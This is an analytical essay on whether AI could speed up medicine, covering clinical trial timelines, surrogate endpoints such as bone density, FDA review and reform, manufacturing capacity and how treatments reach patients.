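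Some harms take years to develop. In late 2023, six years after approving the first CAR-T treatment, the FDA announced that it was investigating cancers of the immune system's T cells in treated patients. Some of these cancers may have grown from the engineered cells. The agency asks companies to follow CAR-T patients for 15 years, but it allows new patients to get the treatment before that follow-up ends, because the cancers that CAR-T treats would kill most of them much sooner.

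Drugs for milder diseases face a stricter test before approval. For a drug taken long-term for a condition that isn't life-threatening, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken it, at least 100 of them for a full year. Even a very well-organised trial would then last about 20 months, with three for start-up, three for recruitment, 12 for treatment and two for analysis.

One reader of Teslo's essay commented at Asimov Press that its reasoning suits today's drugs but not those of an AI smarter than the best researchers. If every patient with a chronic disease were healthy by every available measure a few months into a trial, the reader argued, doctors would hardly insist on 15 years of studies. That is right about proof of benefit, and the events formula supports it. But the amount of safety evidence needed depends on the patient's alternative. A patient with a fatal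 illness can reasonably accept an unknown risk ten years from now. A healthy 50-year-old who would take a pill for decades to prevent heart disease has more reason to wait for long-term safety data, and most of the deaths that medicine might postpone involve diseases that develop over decades.

Once a drug is on the market, AI could find rare harms sooner by looking for unusual patterns in the health records of everyone who takes it, though the first people to take it would still bear the risk.

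### Osteoporosis, where the animal model is good

Osteoporosis thins the bones and mostly affects women after menopause. Researchers can imitate it well in rats by removing the ovaries, which makes the animals lose bone much as women do when their hormone levels fall. This rat model predicts a drug's effect in people so reliably that 83.7 percent of osteoporosis drugs that enter Phase III pass it, compared with 57.8 percent of all drugs, according to Teslo. AI companies hope to make similarly good predictions for every disease before trials begin.

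Trials of drugs to prevent fractures are among the slowest and most expensive in medicine. Phase III typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. The trials have to be this large and long because few people break a bone in any given year, even in a high-risk group, and some of those who do would have broken it anyway in a bad fall.

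The length of a trial depends heavily on what the new drug is compared with. Suppose that 1 percent of untreated patients break a hip each year and that a drug prevents 40 percent of these fractures. A trial needs 161 fractures to detect this effect, and 10,000 patients have about 80 a year, so it takes two years. If a second drug then has to prevent 20 percent of the fractures that still occur on the first, the trial needs 844 fractures. The same 10,000 patients now have only about 54 a year, so it takes nearly 16 years.

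Better prediction could do little to increase the number of osteoporosis drugs that pass Phase III, because that number would rise only 1.2-fold even if every drug passed. Teslo reports that only two candidates remain in late-stage trials, and she attributes the small number to the cost of proving that the drugs work.

Trial costs are probably not the whole explanation. Doctors already have cheap and effective osteoporosis drugs, so a new one would have to be much better to earn back a billion dollars. But broader evidence suggests that companies avoid slow trials. Teslo cites a 2015 study comparing research on blood cancers and solid tumours. The FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, an earlier marker that stands in for the final outcome, in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Private research spending was 112 percent higher on blood cancers.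 Blood cancers differ in other ways, such as being easier to sample, but the study also estimated that each year cut from the time to market raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

Slow trials can therefore harm patients both by delaying the drugs that companies develop and by discouraging companies from developing others. If AI made discovery cheap for every disease but left trials unchanged, money would probably go to diseases with quick trial results, and progress would speed up least for diseases with slow ones.

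### Why ageing is the hardest case

A drug that slowed ageing would do more for life expectancy than a cure for any one disease, and the doubling of lifespan that Amodei describes depends on such a drug. Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case of a slow endpoint, because proving that a drug delays death or adds years of good health could mean following many people for decades.

Drugs against ageing are hard to test partly because their benefit builds up slowly. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. A drug that completely stopped ageing from the first dose would hold that risk constant while the control group's risk kept rising. After one year, the treated group's death rate would still be 92 percent of the control group's.

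The table is for a trial of 20,000 people aged 65, half of whom get the drug. Without the drug, about 1.5 percent would die in the first year. The last column is the approximate time until the difference in deaths is large enough to pass the test used above.

| What the drug does | HR after 1 year | HR after 5 years | HR after 10 years | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows ageing by 20% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 | about 10 years |
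| Slows ageing by half | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.65 | about 6 years |
| Stops ageing | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.42 | about 4 years |

Recruiting 20,000 people would add to these times, and so would participants who stopped taking the drug. A trial in 80-year-olds would be quicker because more of them die each year, but it might not show what the drug does for someone who starts at 50. A trial in 50-year-olds would take far longer, since few of them die each year.

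Even if the best possible anti-ageing drug were available on the day powerful AI arrived, a trial would take about four years to show that it postponed death. A trial of a good but less effective drug would take most of Amodei's ten years. A drug that reversed ageing, and so cut the risk of death at once, could be much faster to test. These estimates are consistent with Amodei's caveat that researchers might not be able to confirm a doubled lifespan within the ten years.

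Researchers can speed up trials by counting more kinds of event. The proposed TAME trial would give the old diabetes drug metformin to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for around six years and count new cases of major age-related diseases as well as deaths. Together these are more common than deaths alone, so the trial can be smaller. Its organisers have struggled for years to raise the money. Metformin is off patent, and no company stands to earn much from proving that it works.

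### More candidates for the same patients

All these calculations assume that trials can find enough patients. The work before trials used to take three to five years, and AI has cut it to between 12 and 18 months, according to industry reports cited in Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way*. In Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value*, Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, says that "too many candidates will hit clinical trials" when companies already struggle to find enough patients.

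Drug developers crowd most heavily around familiar targets. About a quarter of drug development goes to 37 targets, each with 50 or more drugs aimed at it, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets* (2026). The usual number of drugs per target has risen from two or three to seven or eight over the past two decades, according to a16z's *Uneven Frontiers*.

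Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor and self-described believer in AI for biology, made the fullest version of this argument in an October 2026 essay, summarised in *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026). Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and more than 30 against each of at least 30 targets. He thinks AI will increase this crowding, because the models learn from known targets and predict poorly outside them. He expects companies to compete for trial patients, safety testing and manufacturing, and many drugs to lose to treatments doctors already use. He thinks the industry's productivity will fall for three to five years before it improves.

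Booth cites the sequencing of the human genome as a precedent. In 2001, Osborne reported in BioWorld that analysts at Lehman Brothers and McKinsey predicted a flood of new, poorly understood targets would give drug companies "indigestion". The industry's productivity did fall afterward, though it had been falling since 1950. Pearlman adds that companies could learn from the genome only where they might look, so pursuing unproven targets was a gamble. The AI pile-up would instead consist of too many drugs for targets that people already understand.

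Trials that compete for the same patients slow each other down. Suppose 1,000 patients with a disease are willing to join a trial each year, and each trial needs 500, half of them as a control group. One company would finish recruiting in six months. If ten companies started at once and shared the patients equally, all ten would need five years. Testing the ten drugs against one shared control group would cut the total from 5,000 patients to 2,750 and the time to under three years. If AI could pick the two best drugs beforehand, those two could share a control group and finish recruiting in nine months.

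British researchers used a shared control group in the RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments in 2020. Within about three months they found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among hospital patients by about 17 percent. They could detect this modest effect quickly because the comparison included more than 6,400 patients and about a quarter of those on usual care died within four weeks. Many hospitals took part, and the researchers kept the paperwork short.

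Competition can also help patients, and Booth accepts that a crowded field may produce the best drug even if investors lose money. Crowding in one disease area has a limited effect on others, because a hundred cancer programmes do not take patients away from an Alzheimer's trial, although they may compete with it for research staff.

A tenfold speedup would still require a very large number of trials. If progress is proportional to approvals, a century of progress in ten years would take more than 470 new drugs a year, according to BioSpace's *AI will only revolutionize drug discovery and development*. At today's success rate, about 6,000 drugs would have to enter Phase I every year, and about 900 of them would reach Phase III. If each Phase III trial enrolled 2,000 people, those trials alone would need 1.8 million new participants a year. At the 12 percent success rate Narasimhan hopes for,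 about 3,900 drugs would have to enter Phase I each year. Trials of drugs with larger effects would also need fewer patients.

Pearlman argues that more funding does not increase the number of patients or trial sites. That is true of rare diseases, which may have only a few hundred patients. Trials for common diseases have more room to grow. Unger and colleagues estimated in 2024 that only about 7 percent of adult cancer patients in the United States join a treatment trial. Most are never offered a place or live too far from a hospital that runs trials.

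Staff are harder to find quickly. Experts at a January meeting described late-stage research as already strained by rising costs, a limited workforce and the burden on clinicians, according to the Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* (2026). AI can take over much of the paperwork, but someone still has to examine the patients and take blood samples. Investors have begun to look for companies that help run trials as well as those that find molecules, according to Morris (2026), in *Beyond Discovery*. A tenfold expansion would have to draw in many hospitals that run no trials today. They would need to hire and train staff before the extra drugs arrived, without being sure how many were coming.

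## Regulatory approval

By BIO's averages, regulators spend 1.3 of the 10.5 years from Phase I to approval reviewing the trial results. If they answered immediately, the path from Phase I to approval would take 9.2 years, making it 1.14 times as fast. The full 16-year path from idea to approval would be 1.09 times as fast.

Regulators have more influence over the other 9.2 years, because they decide how many trials a company must run and which outcome it must measure. Quicker review doesn't harm patients as long as reviewers still catch the same problems. Asking for less evidence can save years, but it also lets through more drugs that don't work or that cause harm.

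### How long the formal steps take

In the United States, a company that wants to test a drug in people for the first time sends the FDA its animal results and its plan for the trial. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the trial may start. After the last trial, the company applies for approval. The agency takes 60 days to check that the application is complete, then aims to decide within ten months, or within six for a "priority" drug that would greatly improve treatment of a serious condition. The target is therefore 12 months from receipt, or 8 for a priority drug, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*, and major new data from the company can add three months.

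The FDA usually meets these goals. According to its own performance report, it had met them for every new kind of drug from the 2025 financial year that it had decided on. Its review time has fallen from 26.6 months in 1992 to 9.9 months, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). BIO's figure of 1.3 years is longer, probably because it is an average that includes drugs the FDA initially rejected.

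| | United States | European Union | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for a first trial | 30 days | Up to 106 days | 60 working days, or 30 for some innovative drugs | Ethics approval, then notification |
| Standard review of a new drug | 12 months | 210 days, plus pauses and about two months for the final decision | 200 working days | 255 working days |
| Faster review | 8 months | 150 days, plus the same additions | 130 working days | 150 working days |

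Actual approval times differ less than these rules suggest. A comparison of six regulators covering 2015 to 2024 found a median of 356 days at the FDA, 369 in Australia and 430 at the European Medicines Agency, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation. Japan was fastest, at 290 days, and Switzerland slowest, at 444. Moving from the slowest regulator to the fastest would save only five months.

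The rest of the path from trials to patients matters much more than the speed of regulatory review. Al-Faruque (2026) reports a study of drugs approved between 2014 and 2022 in *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets*. The median time from entering trials until insurers or the state would pay was 9.3 years in the United States and 8.9 in Germany, although Germany relies on the slower European review.

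China's regulator approved 76 innovative drugs in 2025, up from 48 the year before, according to China Daily's *Efforts in drug innovation bear fruit as nation sees record approvals* (2026). The increase doesn't show that reviews got faster, because Chinese companies also have many more drugs in development than they used to.

### Starting early trials sooner

Most early trials in Australia need approval only from an ethics committee, which checks both the science and the risk to volunteers. The company then notifies the national regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial but doesn't review it beforehand. In the United States, an ethics committee and the FDA both review the plan. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time, although her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders.

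The FDA's 30-day review can't account for much of that gap. Most of it probably comes from the work a company does before it files, such as extra animal studies and detailed records of how it made the drug. The time saved is small for a single drug but grows when each trial depends on the last one's result. Suppose it takes 12 months to get from a finished design to the first patient in the United States and six months in Australia. A treatment that needed four rounds of redesign, as CAR-T did, would then reach patients two years sooner if it were tested in Australia.

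The American system can also move quickly. In early 2025 the FDA took about a week to allow the use of a CRISPR treatment that doctors and scientists had developed in six months for one baby with a deadly genetic disease. The risk was easy to justify because the baby had few alternatives. Risk is harder to justify in a first trial in healthy volunteers. In London in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure within hours of receiving an experimental antibody, in a trial that the British regulator had approved. The case shows that advance review doesn't prevent every disaster, but also why regulators are reluctant to give it up.

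Australian patients don't get finished drugs sooner than patients elsewhere, because companies apply for approval there later. Papanicolas and colleagues studied 241 drugs and found that companies applied in Australia a median of 18.5 months after they first applied anywhere, compared with 0.6 months in the European Union, according to RAPS. Australia is a small market, and companies file first where they expect to earn the most.

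### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Letting a trial measure a surrogate endpoint instead of the illness itself can save years. The most familiar surrogate is blood pressure. Regulators approve drugs that lower it without requiring each company to prove that its drug prevents strokes, because decades of trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents them.

A surrogate can mislead when a drug changes the marker without helping the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with more irregular beats were more likely to die. When researchers later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, they found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Within about ten months, 63 of 755 treated patients died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

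The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails. In a 2018 review of 25 years of accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, FDA staff found that when companies did confirm a benefit, they did so a median of 3.4 years after approval, so patients got those drugs roughly that much earlier.

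Under current law, the 10.5 years could fall to around seven for AI-designed drugs if the disease is serious and a plausible marker exists. Doctors can use tumour shrinkage as a marker for cancer, and blood pressure and cholesterol for heart disease. Most other diseases that kill slowly have no marker that regulators trust as much.

### Twelve years to accept a bone scan

Bone mineral density in osteoporosis is the best-documented case of a regulator coming to trust a marker. Osteoporosis drug trials are huge because fractures are rare, but a low-dose X-ray scan measures density in minutes, and doctors have used such scans since the late 1980s. The FDA accepted the scans as evidence that a drug worked until a four-year trial of fluoride, in which the drug raised the density of women's spines by about 35 percent but did not reduce spine fractures. The treated women also had more fractures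 elsewhere. Fluoride turned out to make bone denser but more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies had to show that their drugs prevented fractures.

*Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, Teslo's case study for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the effort to reverse that decision. Academics started the effort in 2013 with the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that supports the US government's medical research agency. They needed no new experiments because nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured both bone density and fractures.

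| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The project begins |
| 2016 | The team first asks the FDA to consider density as a surrogate |
| 2018 | The last of the trial data arrive |
| 2022 | The FDA accepts the plan for the evidence |
| August 2023 | The team submits its final evidence |
| March 2024 | The FDA agrees to review it by January 2025 |
| July 2025 | The FDA lets one company, Entera Bio, use density in its own Phase III trial |
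| December 2025 | The FDA accepts density for osteoporosis trials in general |

Drug companies held most of the data. FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016), which the project later updated, lists 55 trials of 14 treatments. Merck had run the ten trials of the osteoporosis drug alendronate, and Novartis had run the eight of zoledronic acid. Some drugs had changed owners, so the team had to find out who now held the results. Then it had to negotiate legal terms with each owner and convert files from many formats into one. The companies were generally willing to help, but the work took about five years.

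The project cost about $2 million over 12 years, less than half a percent of the cost of one large fracture trial. Drug companies paid for most of it, but none made it a priority, because every competitor could use the result. The academics worked on it alongside their other duties and at one point took money from the National Dairy Council. The FDA gave $250,000 in 2024, according to NIH's *Planning for biomarker qualification, implementation and dissemination for BMD* (2024).

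The FDA wanted to know whether drugs that raised bone density more also prevented more fractures, and how much of each drug's effect the change in density explained. The team answered the first question by comparing trials. In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) found that the change in hip density after 24 months accounted for 73 percent of the variation between trials in how well drugs prevented spine fractures, and 71 percent for fractures that patients noticed. The equivalent figure for blood pressure and stroke is about 58 percent, according to IFP.

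Bone density explained about 65 percent of the drugs' effect on hip fractures, but the uncertainty ranged from 31 to 98 percent because few women in the trials broke a hip.

The team couldn't choose an earlier scan because it appears to be a worse guide, though the 12-month and 24-month comparisons include somewhat different trials. Density after 12 months accounted for 59 percent of the variation in how well treatments prevented spine fractures, and only 46 percent for fractures that patients noticed. The FDA (2025) accepted the percentage change in hip density after 24 months, in women past menopause with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture.

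That decision should save a lot of money and a moderate amount of time. IFP expects density trials to need 500 to 1,000 patients instead of 10,000 to 16,000, and to cost less than $100 million instead of $500 million or more. It also expects them to take less than 18 months, but the endpoint takes 24 months to measure. The FDA puts fracture trials at two to five years, so density trials would save at most about three years per drug and sometimes close to nothing.

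Small trials also find fewer harms. Merck abandoned another osteoporosis drug, odanacatib, after a trial of more than 16,000 women showed that it raised the risk of stroke. Suppose that 2 percent of untreated women have a stroke during a trial and that a drug raises that risk by a third. With 500 women in each group, the trial would record about 10 strokes without the drug and 13 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In its file, FNIH proposed larger safety studies after approval, when more people would already be taking the drug.

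Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, warns that a drug with a truly new mechanism may need more evidence, because the FDA based its decision on the kinds of drug tested in past trials. Only two of the trials with 24-month scans tested a drug outside the largest class, drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. Existing surrogates would therefore be least useful for AI-discovered drugs that treat a disease in unfamiliar ways.

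IFP infers from the 12 years that new markers could take several decades, since researchers would first have to collect the data. That may be too pessimistic, because the team had little money and was the first to go through a new process, and the FDA's final review alone took 28 months. A well-funded team with AI could clean and analyse the data in weeks, although companies would still have to share it. But for a disease without past trials of effective drugs, someone has to run those trials and wait to see whether patients get worse. If the outcome takes five years to appear, even a marker that AI found on the first day would take at least five years to validate.

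The FDA can agree to a surrogate for a single drug before accepting it generally, as it did for Entera Bio five months ahead of its general decision. Accelerated approval also requires less evidence. The FDA used it in 2021 for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which clears protein clumps from the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had not found convincing evidence that it slowed the disease. Its maker discontinued the drug in 2024.

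### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the guidance, a company should define the question its model answers, then judge how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong answer would be. For example, a company that relies on a model alone to decide which patients can safely go home after a dose needs much stronger proof that the model works than one whose doctors also check every patient. The guidance doesn't cover AI that only helps discover a drug, and an AI-designed molecule has to pass the same tests as any other.

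The FDA accepted its first AI tool for drug trials, AIM-NASH, in December 2025. It helps pathologists score liver samples from patients with a disease in which fat damages the liver. Several pathologists usually score each sample, and they often disagree. The tool should save time and make the scores more consistent. That would reduce random error, so trials might need fewer patients. But patients in these trials typically take a drug for a year or more before doctors take a second liver sample, and reading the sample faster won't shorten that wait.

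The FDA also uses AI itself. In June 2025 it gave its staff an assistant called Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects and compare documents. One reviewer said AI had cut three-day tasks to minutes. Staff told CNN that Elsa sometimes cited studies that didn't exist, so they had to check its answers. The agency hasn't shown that either change made approvals faster. Its median review times for new drugs in 2025 matched its usual goals, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

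The largest cut in review time comes from the national priority vouchers that the FDA announced in June 2025. A company with a voucher can expect a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. The FDA awards vouchers for drugs that serve national interests, such as lower prices and US manufacturing, so the fastest reviews don't necessarily go to the drugs that would save the most lives. Pink Sheet expects a debate about whether politics will drive these reviews.

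A two-month review would cut the average path from Phase I to approval from 10.5 years to about 9.4. The faster review would matter much more if AI shortened the other stages. If work before trials took half a year and trials took one year, as Amodei hopes, a 12-month review would be about 40 percent of the total time. Cutting it to two months would reduce the total from about 2.5 years to 1.7.

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency would normally ask for one pivotal trial, the kind that decides whether a drug is approved, plus supporting evidence. The traditional standard was two pivotal trials, but the FDA had been moving away from it for years. One study found that the share of new drugs with at least two pivotal trials fell from 81 percent in 1995–1997 to 53 percent in 2015–2017.

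The harm from dropping the second trial depends on how many of the candidate drugs work. A useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial by luck, and a much smaller chance of passing two. The table is based on the assumption that each trial detects 90 percent of drugs that work.

| Of 100 drugs tested | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
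| 50 work | One | 45 | 1.25 |
| 50 work | Two | 40.5 | 0.03 |
| 10 work | One | 9 | 2.25 |
| 10 work | Two | 8.1 | 0.06 |

If half of drug candidates work, regulators who require one pivotal trial instead of two can keep useless drugs below 3 percent of approvals and approve more of the effective ones. If only a tenth work, a fifth of the drugs approved after one trial are useless. Better AI predictions of which candidates work would therefore make it safer to require less evidence, but regulators would first need a reliable record of those predictions. Dropping the second trial would reduce the number of trial patients and the cost more than the time, because companies usually run the two trials at once.

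The clearest change for early trials came in China, where in September 2025 the regulator halved the wait for approval to start trials of some innovative drugs, to 30 working days. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting its maximum wait from 106 days to about 75. The FDA has started to replace some animal tests. Its draft guidance of December 2025 would let makers of many antibodies shorten or skip six-month safety studies in monkeys, which can cost millions of dollars.

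### Deaths from delay and harm from haste

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and a new drug would reach half the patients and prevent a fifth of the deaths among them. Each year of delay would then lead to 10,000 more deaths. Shortening the drug's review from 12 months to two would save about 8,300 people, but wouldn't change how many the drug saves in later years. Accelerated approval, which typically makes a drug available 3.4 years earlier, would save 34,000.

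These deaths are easy to overlook, because nobody can name the people a late drug would have saved. A regulator who approves a harmful drug faces identifiable victims and public anger. This gives regulators a reason to be more cautious than is best for patients, and economists have tried to estimate how much caution is best. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat compared the harm of approving a useless drug with the harm of rejecting a good one. They concluded that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the FDA should accept a 24 to 28 percent chance of approving a useless drug, about ten times the usual 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found the usual standard too loose.

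The strongest evidence for requiring proof that drugs work comes from before 1962, when American companies didn't have to provide it. The FDA later reviewed 3,443 products from that period and found that 1,051, or 31 percent, were not effective. Doctors had prescribed them for years without noticing. A drug can pass its trials and still do great harm. Merck's painkiller Vioxx was sold from 1999 to 2004, and a later study led by an FDA scientist estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

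Accelerated approval has a mixed record. In 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had given full approval to 29 of these uses, in some cases accepting another surrogate measure as confirmation, and companies or the FDA had withdrawn 10. Only 20, or 43 percent, had been shown to help patients live longer or better.

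The record doesn't prove that accelerated approval causes a net loss of life. If each of the 20 uses that helped patients saved the same number of life-years during its head start, the other 26 would each have to lose more than three quarters of that number to cancel the gain. An ineffective cancer drug can do that if it keeps patients from a better treatment, but most patients in these groups had few alternatives. Some of the 26 may also work, though no one has proved it.

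Slow confirmation that drugs work after accelerated approval is the larger problem. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A larger trial showed in 2019 that it didn't help, but it stayed on the market until 2023. A 2022 law lets the FDA require a confirming trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and makes withdrawal quicker. If AI led to many more accelerated approvals, the confirming trials would also compete for patients, who have little reason to join a trial when they can already get the drug.

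### Proposals from interested parties

OpenAI, which sells AI to researchers and drug companies, calls clinical trials "the real bottleneck" but proposes no change to approval rules. It wants governments to open up medical data, give public researchers access to advanced AI, expand laboratories and trial capacity, and train scientists. Giving researchers that access would create customers for OpenAI's own products. It cites a forecast that AI could cut the time drugs spend in trials by more than 20 percent. That would save about 1.8 years, which is longer than the average regulatory review.

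Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, wants the United States to adopt Australia's system for most first human trials of conventional small-molecule drugs. Accredited ethics committees with more scientific expertise would review the plans, and the FDA would be notified and could still halt a trial. The FDA would keep full control over riskier products such as new gene therapies. The idea is plausible because Australia has used this system for more than thirty years, but nobody has measured how much time it saves or compared how often volunteers are harmed under the two systems.

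The cheapest proposal, drawn from IFP's account of the bone-density project, is for governments to pay for validating surrogates and help researchers get old trial data. For the price of one $500 million fracture trial, they could fund 250 projects the size of the bone-density project, which took 12 years. IFP wants these reforms and chose a case that supports them, but the companies that would gain from a shared surrogate did underfund the project. Better funding would help most where trial data already exist, and least for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where few drugs have worked well enough to show what a good surrogate looks like.

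## Manufacturing, delivery and uptake

An approved drug saves lives only if a company makes enough of it, somebody pays for it and patients take it. Amodei expects little trouble with these steps, though he concedes that many existing treatments have not reached everyone who needs them. He says of medicines that "once developed they generally are successfully deployed and used", unlike nuclear power or supersonic flight, which worked but ran into regulation or misplaced fears. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could spread to even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

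### Making enough doses

Most pills contain small molecules, which chemists assemble in ordinary reactors. A plant can usually switch from one pill to another. Dattani and Trefethen, who present the podcast *Hard Drugs*, point out that the active ingredient may cost only pennies. Antibodies are much larger, and only living cells make them well. The cells grow for about two weeks in steel tanks that can hold 20,000 litres. Workers then separate the antibody from everything else in the tank.

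mRNA vaccines are simpler to make than CAR-T therapies or many gene therapies. Enzymes copy the RNA in a few hours, and machines wrap it in droplets of fat. CAR-T is much harder to scale because each batch starts with one patient's own cells and treats only that patient. Many gene therapies need viruses to carry the new gene, and manufacturers have to grow those viruses in living cells.

The figures in the table are rough, and the costs leave out research, profit and delivery.

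| Type of treatment | What the maker needs | Time to add capacity | Cost to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills | Chemical reactors and tablet presses | Months in an existing plant, 2–3 years for a new one | Pennies a pill |
| Antibodies | Large sterile tanks and purification lines | 3–5 years for a new plant | More than $10 a gram |
| mRNA vaccines | Small reactors and machines that add the fat | About half a year in a converted plant | $1–3 a dose |
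| Cell and gene therapies | Sterile rooms, viruses and highly trained staff | Years, and each CAR-T batch takes 2–5 weeks | Tens of thousands of dollars a patient, or more |

A drug's price can be far above its manufacturing cost. At $10 a gram, the antibody in a standard 200-milligram dose of the cancer drug pembrolizumab would cost $2, but the US list price is more than $11,000. Cheaper manufacturing would do little for these patients, but it matters more for diseases of poverty. Trefethen, who works at a foundation that funds medical research, would like children in West Africa to receive an antibody against malaria before each rainy season. He says that after 50 years of improvements, antibodies are still too expensive for public budgets to cover this. A 300-milligram injection, the higher dose that researchers have tested in Malian schoolchildren, would contain $3 worth of antibody at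 $10 a gram. The vial, the cold transport and the health worker's time could easily cost another $3.

Production scales up fastest when a suitable building and trained staff already exist. BioNTech bought a plant in Marburg, Germany, from Novartis in the autumn of 2020, along with about 300 experienced staff. It began making COVID-19 vaccine there in February 2021, and the European regulator licensed the site in March. During the same months, Pfizer cut the time to produce a batch from 110 days to about 60.

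New plants take much longer to build. In 2024 Novo Nordisk announced a $4.1 billion plant in North Carolina to fill injection pens with drugs such as semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss medicine, and expected to finish it in stages between 2027 and 2029. The FDA listed semaglutide as in shortage from 2022 to February 2025, even though it was one of the world's most profitable drugs.

AI could help engineers find better production conditions, as GPT-5 did for one protein at Ginkgo. It could also check the records that staff keep for every batch. Robots already fill most vials. Other steps take a minimum amount of time. The standard test for contamination in an injected drug takes 14 days because any microbes need time to grow. Regulators usually want 6 to 12 months of data on how well a drug keeps in storage, though a company can collect these during its trials.

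When a drug is slow to manufacture, the best solution may be to choose a different molecule. Semaglutide is a small protein-like chain. People who take it as a daily 25-milligram pill need about 73 times as much of the ingredient as people who inject 2.4 milligrams once a week, because the stomach destroys most of it. Eli Lilly's orforglipron acts on the same receptor but is a small molecule, so ordinary chemical plants can make it. An AI that designed drugs to be easy to manufacture could make such substitutions routine. Dattani suggests another substitution, using CAR-T cells from one donor to treat many patients.

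Companies could also build plants before they know whether a drug works. Since 42 percent of drugs that enter Phase III fail, a company that builds a $2 billion plant during the trial would lose $840 million on average, unless the plant can make something else. If AI raised the pass rate to 90 percent, the expected loss would fall to $200 million. Better predictions could therefore bring forward the first large deliveries, even if construction were no faster.

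### How long treatments take to reach half of the people who need them

The table compares several treatments from the past thirty years.

| Treatment | First approved | Share reached | Time from approval to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines, high-income countries | December 2020 | About three quarters by the end of 2021 | About 7 months |
| COVID-19 vaccines, low-income countries | December 2020 | About 9% by the end of 2021, a quarter by the end of 2022 | Not reached |
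| Combination treatment for HIV, worldwide | 1996 | More than three quarters by 2026 | About 20 years |
| Modern hepatitis C cure, worldwide | December 2013 | 20% of those eligible by 2024 | Not reached after 11 years |
| GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, United States | June 2021 (semaglutide) | About 30% of adults with obesity by mid-2026 | Not reached after 5 years |
| Lenacapavir for HIV prevention, low- and middle-income countries | June 2025 | 189,000 people by November 2026 | Not reached after 17 months |

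COVID-19 vaccines spread through rich countries faster than any earlier vaccine. In poor countries the main problem in 2021 was supply, because rich countries had bought most of the early doses and India restricted exports during its own wave of infections. Doses were plentiful in 2022, but by then many people had already caught the virus and saw less need for a vaccine, and health services lacked staff to give it. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year. They estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had vaccinated 40 percent of its population by the end of 2021.

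Deaths from hepatitis C fell by only 12 percent between 2015 and 2024, although a 12-week course of generic pills costs less than $100 in many countries. About 68 million people have been eligible for treatment since 2015, and a fifth of them, about 13.6 million, have received it. That is roughly 1.5 million people a year, while 0.9 million catch the virus each year. In 2024, 11 million people knew they were infected but had not been treated. These figures come from the WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026*.

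Egypt did far better with the same medicines. It once had one of the highest infection rates in the world, but it tested more than 60 million people and negotiated low prices. By 2023 it had diagnosed 87 percent of infected people and treated 93 percent of those diagnosed, or about 81 percent of all infected people.

GLP-1 drugs, the group that includes semaglutide, have spread quickly among people who can pay. The share of American adults taking them to lose weight rose from 3 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2026, according to HealthDay's *GLP-1 Use Hits Record High As Medicare Opens Access To Weight-Loss Drugs* (2026). The 30 percent in the table is approximate because it divides that 11 percent by the 36.4 percent of adults who have obesity. Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans, excludes weight-loss drugs from its normal drug coverage, but in July 2026 it started a temporary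 programme that charges eligible patients $50 a month.

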